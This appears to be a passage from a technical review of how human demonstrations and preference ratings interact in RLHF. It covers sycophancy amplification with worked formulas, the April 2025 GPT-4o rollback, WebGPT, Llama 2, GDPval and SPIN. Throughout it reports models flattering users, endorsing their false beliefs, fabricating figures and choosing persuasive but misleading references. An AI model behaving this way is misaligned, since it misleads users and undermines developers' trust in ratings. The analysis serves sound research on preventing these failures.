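The contrast is sharpest for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only categories with more than 100 comparisons but don't give the exact counts for these two results. With 100 comparisons in each, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points, so the gap of almost 26 points is unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain.

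They attribute the contrast partly to the protocol, meaning who the raters are, which examples the raters see and what they are asked to decide. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick whichever response they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may judge with values more explicitly in mind. Language probably isn't the reason, since the English part of Community Alignment has a margin of only +0.7%. But the prompts and responses also differ between the collections, so researchers would have to show raters the same pairs under each protocol to isolate its effect.

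In Chatbot Arena, the margin by which preferred responses were more agreeable than the alternatives rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes claims. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the preferred response was slightly less agreeable than the alternative, with a margin of −3.5%.

Even justified agreement could cause trouble in training. If most claims in a collection are valid, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward agreement with invalid claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but trained no reward models on these preferences, so they don't know how strong the effect would be. They suggest checking the margins by type of claim before training and reweighting the data where necessary.

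### Users judging advice about themselves

People may value agreement most when the answer is about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also tested how such affirmation affects users, in experiments with a total of 2,405 participants.

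The paper's earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people read about an interpersonal conflict in which other people had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read a response that either took the narrator's side or didn't, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

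| Effect of the sycophantic response | Hypothetical conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1–7 scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7 scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Average rating of response quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward that advice.

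This is consistent with the weak margins in the Meta study, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately varied whether responses affirmed the user, while many pairs in ordinary preference data are equally agreeable. They also studied personal conflicts, and Chatbot Arena voters likewise preferred agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite further evidence from *ELEPHANT*, another 2026 paper by Cheng and collaborators, which found that preferred responses affirmed the user slightly more than rejected ones across four data sets.

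### How optimization amplifies a small bias

As with length, a small bias toward agreement in the ratings can have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this happens. They consider prompts x in which the user holds a false belief, and define A(x, y) as 1 if the answer y endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to prefer one kind over the other. For each such pair, let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. The bias on a prompt is the average of

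log(P / (1 − P))

over these pairs, with answers drawn from the policy before reinforcement learning. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the gap between the mean reward of agreeing answers and the mean reward of correcting ones. When 55% of raters prefer agreement in every pair, the gap is log(55/45), or 0.20.

Agreement can win a majority of votes without producing a positive gap. Suppose the agreeing answers beat nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so good that they beat it only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the gap is −0.09 because the logarithm gives more weight to the lopsided defeats.

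Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if the bias exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the preference shares, and all true and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the shares lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is one percentage point, the bias must exceed 0.11, which it does for the 55% preference. If the error is two points, the bias must exceed 0.22. The 55% preference falls short of that, so a positive gap is no longer guaranteed, although it is still possible.

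With a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy then changes the rate of agreement on a prompt by

Cov(A, e^(r/λ)) / E[e^(r/λ)]

where the covariance and the average are over the initial policy's answers. Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/λ) than correcting ones. If p is the initial rate of agreement, and m_1 and m_0 are those averages for agreeing and correcting answers, the new rate is

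p · m_1 / (p · m_1 + (1 − p) · m_0)

Suppose the fine-tuned model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement 55% of the time. Assume for simplicity that all agreeing answers share one reward and all corrections share another. At λ = 1 the ratio m_1/m_0 is 55/45, and the rate of agreement rises only to 23%. At λ = 0.1 the ratio is (55/45)^10, or about 7.4, and the rate rises to 65%.

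The result also depends on the initial policy. If it endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, optimization at λ = 0.1 would raise the rate to 7%. If it never endorsed the belief, the rate would stay at zero, since reweighting can't create answers that the policy doesn't produce.

When optimization is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the difference in mean reward between agreeing answers and corrections, but as optimization gets stronger, the best answers of each kind matter more. Suppose every correction has reward 0.1, while 90% of agreeing answers have reward 0 and 10% have reward 0.5, for a lower average of 0.05. Starting from 20% agreement, weak optimization (λ = 1) lowers the rate slightly, to 19%. Strong optimization (λ = 0.1) raises it to 59%, and nearly all of that comes from the few agreeing answers with high reward. A developer who checks only average rewards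 could miss this increase.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions with known answers, after adding a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

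These results could explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimized against the preference model behind Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to praise text that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they chose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers became less likely to repeat the user's mistakes.

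### Barring an increase in agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all policies that endorse the user's false belief no more often than the initial policy, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary result of reinforcement learning. There is exactly one, and a developer can obtain it by training on

r(x, y) − κ(x) · A(x, y)

with the penalty

κ(x) = max{0, λ · log(m_1/m_0)}

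The penalty is zero if agreement wouldn't have increased without it. In the 55% example, κ is 0.20, which cancels the reward gap and returns the rate of agreement from 65% to 20%. The penalty lowers the reward of all agreeing answers equally, so it doesn't change which of them the policy favors. In the example with a few high-reward agreeing answers, κ is 0.18, and those few still make up 94% of the agreeing answers after the correction.

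Separate penalties for every prompt would take a lot of compute to calculate and might not generalize to new prompts. A single penalty for all prompts can keep the average rate of agreement at its initial level, but the rate may still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The penalty also requires a detector that can tell during training when the user's belief is false and the answer endorses it. People can imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can accept a false premise without explicitly agreeing. If the detector misses such answers, training can push the model toward them, a form of the bias substitution seen with length penalties. The researchers didn't train a model with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward when choosing the best of several answers.

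Even a perfect detector would only keep agreement at the initial policy's rate. If that policy reproduces the demonstrations, the correction in effect caps agreement at the demonstrators' own rate, so the protection it offers depends on how often they side with mistaken users.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

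The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable responses, and in the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

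An added reward signal can reverse the effect of the main one if its weight is large enough. OpenAI has not published the weights, but suppose the main reward favors correction over agreement by 0.3, while the thumbs data favor agreement by 0.5. If the thumbs data have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the combined reward favors agreement once w exceeds 0.375. Below that point, the thumbs data only weaken the preference for correction.

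User preferences also influenced the decision to release the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. The rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

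In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help with advice that users later regret, but it wouldn't help if they never learn that the advice was bad.

The episode shows that users can approve of a model whose behavior its developer rejects, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly. In the Meta study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a prompt designed to elicit sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The profiles were synthetic and more explicit than most real memories,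 so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

Replacing human raters with AI judges may not remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness penalized responses that challenged the user's position. After 1,000 training steps, versions of a small Llama model trained with instructions that emphasized a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for versions trained with instructions that emphasized its opposite. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

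### Whether demonstrators agree less

Agreement can cause a conflict between demonstrations and comparisons only if demonstrators side with mistaken users less often than raters' choices imply a model should. None of these studies measured how often the demonstrations used to train a model side with mistaken users.

The closest substitute for contractors' answers comes from Cheng and colleagues, who collected human answers to personal questions from advice columnists and Reddit. Among the human answers that clearly took a position, 39% affirmed the user's action, and models affirmed it more often. But columnists write for an audience as well as for the person who asked, and the Reddit answers were the ones readers gave the most votes. The Reddit answers may show that bystanders reward blunt advice, but they can't show how a contractor would answer a user's question.

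The misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues also included brief corrections written by people, which told the user only that the claim was wrong. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above the brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the claim was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, and even on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher only 45% of the time. Most of the 95% therefore seems to reflect the missing explanation rather than a preference for agreement. One-sentence corrections from demonstrators could score below sycophantic answers even if raters don't value agreement for its own sake.

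Some evidence suggests that demonstrations also contribute to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning were probably part of the cause. Their experiment doesn't separate the two, so the model could have learned to agree with people from the web text used in pretraining, even if the demonstrators corrected users whenever necessary.

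A developer could check for this conflict by applying the Meta grader to demonstrations, preferred answers and rejected answers for the same set of prompts, where every prompt contains a claim known to be false. If the samples are independent, the developer would need about 1,100 prompts to distinguish a 20% rate of inappropriate agreement in demonstrations from a 25% rate in preferred answers. As with length, the developer needs the rejected answers to distinguish the raters' preference for agreement from the model's own tendency to agree.

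The results would also depend on who or what wrote the demonstrations. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". If an existing model learned from earlier ratings to agree with users, the next model will learn the same habit from its demonstrations. The demonstrations and comparisons might then show no conflict over agreement, because both would reflect the raters' preferences.

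## When raters prefer the model's text to human writing

Raters can also compare a demonstration with the model's own answer to the same prompt, and they sometimes prefer the model's.

### WebGPT and its demonstrators

In an early test of this kind at OpenAI, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web before answering a question. Contractors wrote 6,209 demonstrations using a browser with nearly the same information and commands as the model's. The demonstrations were mostly answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", supported with passages quoted from web pages. Contractors also made 21,548 comparisons, almost all between two model answers.

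The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the demonstrations. It then produced 64 answers to each test question, and a reward model trained on about 16,000 of the comparisons selected the highest-scoring one. Raters preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

Different instructions probably don't explain this result. Demonstrators and raters both learned that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy sources. Hurried work is also a less likely cause than in many projects, because Nakano and colleagues paid contractors by the hour. They don't give the rate, but most contractors who answered a survey considered the pay fair. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. Most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, and labelers agreed with one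 another 73% of the time.

The taste of a few individuals could still have influenced the results. Ten contractors from Upwork and 46 from the data company Surge AI supplied the data, but the five most active provided about half of it. Nakano and colleagues don't report whether the same people wrote and judged. The comparison was also uneven, because the model had 64 attempts at each question and the contractor had one.

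In a separate test, raters preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors for this test, gave them minimal instructions and removed the references from the model's answers. The writers, judges and instructions all differ from those behind the 56% result, so the 13-point gap cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with their own demonstrators more meaningful. Many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers, and people there ask for original, simple explanations, which the raters were not told to reward.

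### Why imitation should stop at 50%

Nakano and colleagues remark that one would not expect raters to prefer a model's answers to the demonstrators' more than 50% of the time if the model only imitates demonstrations. A perfect imitator draws its answers from the same distribution as the demonstrators, so if raters can't tell which answer came from the model, each is equally likely to win.

The 175-billion-parameter model probably fell short of 50% before selection. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-only model 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this result and the 56% together imply that the imitation-only model would beat the demonstrators about 37% of the time:

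σ(log(56/44) − log(68/32)) = 0.37

Nakano and colleagues add that imitation might exceed 50% after all if the policy is less noisy than the people it imitates. Suppose demonstrators write a good answer 70% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, and raters choose the good answer over the poor one 90% of the time. A model that has learned to give only the good answer will win

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62%

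of comparisons, although it never writes anything that the demonstrators didn't.

A win rate above 50% therefore doesn't establish a conflict. In this example, a single reward explains both groups' choices. The raters' choices imply that the good answer's reward is higher by log 9, or 2.20, and the demonstrators' choices fit the same reward at a temperature of 2.59. The demonstrators would conflict with the raters only if they wrote the poor answer more often than the good one.

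### Llama 2 and the end of a writing budget

Two years later, a similar observation led Meta to shift its annotation budget from demonstrations to preference comparisons. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's researchers set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources and paid for a smaller number of better ones. They then compared 180 human-written answers with samples from a model fine-tuned on such data. To their surprise, the samples were often competitive with the human answers. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and eventually gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons.

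That is about 51 comparisons for every demonstration, against 3.5 in WebGPT, so a joint objective with equal weights would nearly ignore the demonstrations.

The evidence for this decision was thin. The paper gives no win rate for the 180 examples and doesn't mention blinding. Even a careful count of 180 independent comparisons would have a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. But the researchers only needed to decide where additional spending would help most, and rough parity may have been enough for that.

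Their explanation has two parts. The first is that annotators' writing varies a great deal, so a model that imitates it also learns from the worst examples. Comparisons teach the reward model to give those examples low scores, which is the noise reduction that Nakano and colleagues had in mind. The second is that imitation limits a model to the writing ability of the best annotators, whereas people can judge answers they couldn't have written. The researchers compare this to appreciating art without being an artist. They offer the explanation as an interpretation and don't test how well their annotators judged or wrote.

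### Professionals judging professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with experienced professionals, who are a higher standard to beat than contractors. OpenAI recruited people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Tasks went through an average of five human reviews, and professionals took about seven hours on average to complete one.

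Other professionals from the same occupation then compared unlabeled deliverables for 220 of the tasks. The researchers sampled each model three times per task, and three people graded each sample, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, won or tied 47.6% of the time, so the human deliverable was better in the other 52.4%. If ties counted as half a win, as they did for WebGPT, the model's result would be lower than 47.6%. How much lower is unclear, because published figures for GPT-5 are inconsistent about whether ties are included. Patwardhan and colleagues report a 39.0% win rate for GPT-5 in their cost analysis and define a win as the model's work being better, while CoinGeek reports 38.8% for wins and ties together.

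These models are now old. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test with longer assignments. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* places Claude Opus 5.5 first on a derivative called GDPval-AA v2.1, with a rating of 1866 against 1857 for the next model. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a nine-point gap means an expected win rate of about 51%. Both results suggest that professionals would now choose model work more often than in 2025, but because they compare models with one another, they don't measure how often professionals would choose it over a colleague's.

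Blinding was imperfect in the original study. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes named itself. Graders who recognized a model could have favored or penalized it. Professionals also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Other professionals who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings.

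A win rate also doesn't show how serious the losses are, because an ordinary comparison gives a dangerous answer the same label as one that is only slightly worse than the alternative. Raters judged GPT-5's work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the new ratings, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

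In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis calls GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models, although developers still report it widely. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* summarizes the objection that each prompt contains every detail the model needs, while real workers have to find much of it themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length. On GDPx, where models work inside simulated workplaces, the best model scores only 12%. That score doesn't come from comparisons with human work, so it can't show whether a rater would prefer the model's work or a human's. But it suggests that parity with humans on well-specified tasks may not extend to a whole job.

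### Better judgment, surface polish or different aims

Raters may prefer the model's text because its polish sways them, because they want something the demonstrators weren't trying to provide, or because people can recognize better writing than they can produce. A win rate alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

The answers a person can produce depend on how well they write, but picking the better of two existing answers depends on how well they judge. Suppose the quality of a contractor's drafts follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. A rater who writes no better than the contractor, but picks the better of two drafts 75% of the time, will choose drafts that average 0.28 standard deviations above the contractor's mean. A rater who always picked the better draft would gain 0.56. With enough samples and comparisons, a model can therefore learn to write better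 than any of its teachers could.

The same process can select for polish. The highest of 64 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. If a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with substance and 0.5 with polish, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers raises each by about 1.2 standard deviations. Raters then have good reason to prefer the chosen answer, but some may be responding to its polish.

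Additional tests could help to separate the explanations.

| Test | People judge better than they write | Raters are swayed by polish | The groups have different aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators judge the same pairs blind | They also choose the model's text | They may choose it too, unless they check it closely | They choose the human text |
| An editor gives both texts the same style and layout | The preference remains | The preference shrinks | The preference remains if the aims concern content |
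| Raters get more time and help with checking facts | The preference remains or grows | The preference shrinks | The preference remains |
| Someone uses each text for its intended purpose | The model's text works better | The model's text works no better | The result depends on whose purpose the test measures |

WebGPT offers some support for better judgment. Its demonstrators and raters worked to similar criteria, and raters spent about ten minutes per comparison. But the model's answers were only about as accurate as the demonstrators', so its advantage must have come from something else, possibly useful extra information or a more convincing presentation.

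Nakano and colleagues worried that presentation could affect ratings. They asked raters whether a reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without requiring them to research whether it was true. This makes rating more consistent, but it rewards the model for selecting references that will persuade a rater, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Raters also found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

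In GDPval, appearance affected raters' preferences. Claude Opus 4.1 was stronger on formatting and layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, yet Claude scored higher. The researchers then instructed GPT-5 to check its work, partly by converting each page to an image and looking for faults. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers also told it to check that it had met the request, so formatting may not account for the whole gain. A preference for good formatting also isn't necessarily a bias, because a client can't use a slide whose text runs off the page.

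Usage data can't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use of its frontier models. This suggests that the graders and paying customers value some of the same things, but polish can impress customers too.

The best evidence of different aims or tastes remains the literary study, where general readers liked the prompted models' excerpts and MFA-trained readers did not. GDPval reduces such differences by matching writers and judges by occupation. But two lawyers may still disagree about whether a memo should be brief or exhaustive, and an agreement rate of 71% is consistent with such disagreement.

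### Opposite labels on the same pair

Some training methods always treat the human text as the winner. One is SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, a baseline in the AIHF experiments. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. The model answers the prompts in the demonstration data, and each answer becomes the loser in a pair whose winner is the demonstration. After training on these pairs, the updated model generates new losers and the process repeats.

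Let y_h be the demonstration and y_m the model's answer. With π_t as the model that generated y_m and π as the model in training, SPIN calculates the margin

u = β · log(π(y_h | x)/π_t(y_h | x)) − β · log(π(y_m | x)/π_t(y_m | x))

and minimizes the average of −log σ(u). A positive margin means that training has raised the demonstration's probability relative to the model's answer. DPO uses the same kind of loss, except that a rater determines the winner.

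Chen and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, SPIN settles only when the model reproduces the distribution of the demonstrations. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, each round produces

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · (π_data(y | x)/π_t(y | x))^(1/β)

where π_data is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose a model writes the long beach summary 60% of the time, while demonstrators write it 20% of the time. At β = 2, one round of SPIN lowers the model's share to 38%, the next lowers it to 28%, and further rounds bring it closer to 20%. The raters' 70% preference for the long summary plays no part. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers puts a ceiling on the model's performance.

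Chen and colleagues' experiments with SPIN didn't test the limit set by the quality of human writing, because the demonstrations were UltraChat dialogues written by a model. They noticed a persistent gap in quality between those answers and their 7-billion-parameter model's own. SPIN raised the model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The method assumes that the demonstration is better than the model's answer, which was usually true in these experiments but stops being true once raters prefer the model's text.

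In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The answer in the data set includes a disclaimer that it lacks current figures and lists buses as historically the most popular choice. The model's answer gives exact shares for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which the researchers suspect it made up. SPIN labels the cautious answer as the winner, but a rater who can't check the figures might prefer the model's answer because it is more specific. If the developer trains on both SPIN pairs and ratings, the same pair would then appear twice in training with opposite labels.

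The SPIN loss for this pair is −log σ(u), and the rater's loss is −log σ(−u). Gradient descent on the SPIN loss pushes the margin u up with strength σ(−u), while descent on the rater's loss pushes it down with strength σ(u).

| Margin u | SPIN's push toward the demonstration | Rater's push toward the model's answer | Net push toward the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | +0.46 |
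| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |

Training starts at u = 0, where the two gradients cancel exactly for every parameter because both losses depend on the parameters only through u. The model therefore learns nothing from the pair about which answer is better. But if other examples move the margin in either direction, the combined loss pulls it back to zero, so contradictory pairs hold the model to its starting point. If SPIN and DPO use different reference models, the two losses still oppose each other but balance at a nonzero margin.

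When many raters judge the pair, their combined influence depends on how strongly they agree. Let q be the share who prefer the model's answer, and let w be the weight of the SPIN loss relative to the average loss over the raters' votes. The combined loss is lowest when

σ(u) = (w + 1 − q)/(w + 1)

At w = 1 and q = 0.7, this is 0.65. The margin is 0.62, and training favors the demonstration even though 70% of raters chose the other answer. For training to favor the raters' choice, w has to be below 2q − 1, which is 0.4 in this case and 0.12 at WebGPT's 56%. In AIHF, the demonstration gradient doesn't weaken as the margin grows, so a weight of 1 or more outweighs any opposing vote on such a pair.

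The contradiction can also stay hidden when raters compare only model answers. A reward model can then fit both sources by ranking model answers as the raters do and adding a bonus for text that looks human, since no pair in the data contradicts the bonus. SPIN encourages such a bonus because it trains the model to distinguish demonstrations from its own samples, and habits such as frequent em dashes may be enough to tell them apart. The policy could learn to drop these habits without giving better answers.

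### Rating, replacing and fading out demonstrations

A developer can avoid opposite labels by rating the demonstrations before training on them. Raters would compare each demonstration with an answer from the current model, without knowing which is which. At the speed of WebGPT's contractors, rating each of the 6,209 demonstrations once would take about 1,030 hours, on top of the roughly 1,550 hours spent writing them.

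One rating per pair may not be enough. If every rater independently matches the majority view with the same probability, a 73% agreement rate between raters implies that this probability is about 84%. A single vote would then mislabel about 16% of pairs, and the majority of three votes about 7%. In practice, the errors would fall mainly on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm.

**Dropping the demonstrations that lose** is the simplest next step, but it can discard much of the data. At a 56% win rate, best-of-64 answers would eliminate more than half of WebGPT's demonstrations. Dropping them also transfers the raters' preferences into the demonstrations. In the beach summaries example, suppose the model writes the long version half the time and raters have no preference between two summaries of the same kind. Short demonstrations then survive 40% of the time and long ones 60%. After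 one pass, the share of long summaries among the demonstrations rises from 20% to 27%. This reduces the conflict only by removing some of the evidence against the raters' view.

The developer could instead **replace the losing demonstration** with the model's answer. Meta's researchers did something close to this for Llama 2. They sampled several answers to each prompt, treated the one with the highest reward as the "new gold standard" and fine-tuned the model on it. The quality of human writing then no longer limits the demonstrations, but any mistake in the reward model affects them as well as the reward.

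**Rewriting** keeps a person involved. A demonstrator could correct the model's answer and add what is missing, which uses people's ability to judge text they couldn't have written from scratch. Rewriting also makes fabrications easier to remove, if the demonstrator has time to check the facts.

Patwardhan and colleagues' cost analysis suggests when starting with the model's work saves time. They consider a professional who reviews the model's deliverable and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. On the 220 tasks, a review took 109 minutes and the full task 404. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the procedure would be 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. Ignoring the model's running time, the procedure saves time if the model succeeds on more than 109/404, or 27%, of tasks. Correcting a flawed deliverable might save more time than starting over. But demonstrations produced this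 way are partly the model's work, so they don't provide an independent check on its habits.

Finally, the developer could let **the demonstration term fade** as the model improves. The condition w < 2q − 1 suggests when it should reach zero. As long as most raters prefer the demonstration, any positive weight agrees with them. Just after the model overtakes the demonstrators, even a small weight can reverse the raters' narrow majority. One possible rule is therefore

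w = w_0 · max(0, 1 − 2q)

which cuts an initial weight w_0 by 80% when q reaches 0.4 and removes it at 0.5. The developer should apply the rule separately to each kind of prompt. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and progressively worse on longer ones, so a single average could discard demonstrations where people still write better answers. The KL penalty would also continue to favor the demonstrators' style if the reference model had learned from them.

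Fading the demonstrations is safe only if q measures quality. A policy that learns to impress raters with polish will also increase q, and fading would then remove the demonstrations when they are most needed to counteract the raters' bias. The developer should estimate q from slow, expert comparisons kept separate from the ratings used for training. One judgment on each of 400 independent prompts would give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points and cost about $34,000, at GDPval's average review cost of $86, which assumes median wages.

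## Giving one source priority

A developer who lets the demonstration term fade gives raters the final say, and one who pools all the data favors whichever group supplied more of it. Neither developer has asked who is in a better position to judge. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers should decide what role people's judgments play, because the role affects whom they should hire, what they should ask and when they may overrule the answers.

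### Three roles for human judgment

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people whose judgments train a model. In the extension role, annotators decide cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any answer they disagree with.

In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find an expression offensive. Designers who ignore such evidence are being irrational.

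In the authority role, annotators' decisions bind the designers because of who the annotators are, whether or not they know more. A single contractor lacks this authority, but Coyne suggests that a randomly chosen, representative group could gain it if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

Developers have used more than one of these roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's researchers let the HH-RLHF crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, an approach Coyne classes as evidence.

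Coyne doesn't discuss disagreements between writers and raters, but each role implies a way to resolve them.

| Role | What a disagreement means | What should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | At least one group has misjudged what the designers want | The designers' own choices on a sample |
| Evidence about facts | At least one group is wrong | Each group's accuracy on questions with known answers |
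| Evidence about a community's views | The groups may represent different people | How well each group represents the people concerned |
| Authority | One group may have standing that the other lacks | How the developer selected each group and what it agreed to let them decide |

Under extension, the designers would compare short and long summaries themselves. If they choose the long version 25% of the time, the beach writers' 20% is closer to the designers' judgment than the raters' 70%, and ten thousand more ratings wouldn't change that. In the early summarization experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with one another. A developer who treats labelers as an extension would have good reason to overrule them in that case.

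For facts, accuracy determines how much weight each person deserves. Suppose a demonstrator answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a rater 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If neither answer is more likely in advance, then when they disagree the demonstrator is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%

Two raters who agree with each other don't outweigh the demonstrator, but three do, and they are right 59% of the time. This calculation fails if the raters share a misconception, because they will all make the same mistake.

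If the question is what a community prefers, both groups may be right. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the general readers may be a better guide for a popular storytelling app, while the MFA writers may be a better guide for a literary magazine. Coyne recommends recording the share of people who hold each view instead of only the majority's choice, since the spread of opinion is part of what the developer is trying to learn.

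Usually neither writers nor raters have the greater authority, because developers seldom choose either group to represent the public. If a developer did give a representative panel the power to decide a question, hired writers could not overrule it on the grounds that they were more skilled. They could still show the panel what a good answer looks like.

Coyne warns against combining incompatible roles. A developer can't claim that raters speak for the public and also dismiss those who disagree with the designers. To avoid this, Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions. The designers could decide the tone, because a company has an interest in how its product sounds, while people with the relevant knowledge judge factual accuracy. Most methods that researchers have tested are cruder and give one source priority on every question.

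### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

A developer who trusts only the demonstrators can leave out the comparisons. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng and colleagues use what is in effect the AIHF objective without its preference term. They begin with supervised fine-tuning and then repeat three steps. The current policy answers the prompts, a reward model learns to score each demonstration above the policy's answer, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the new reward. The reward model's loss is

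−log σ(r(x, y_demo) − r(x, y_own))

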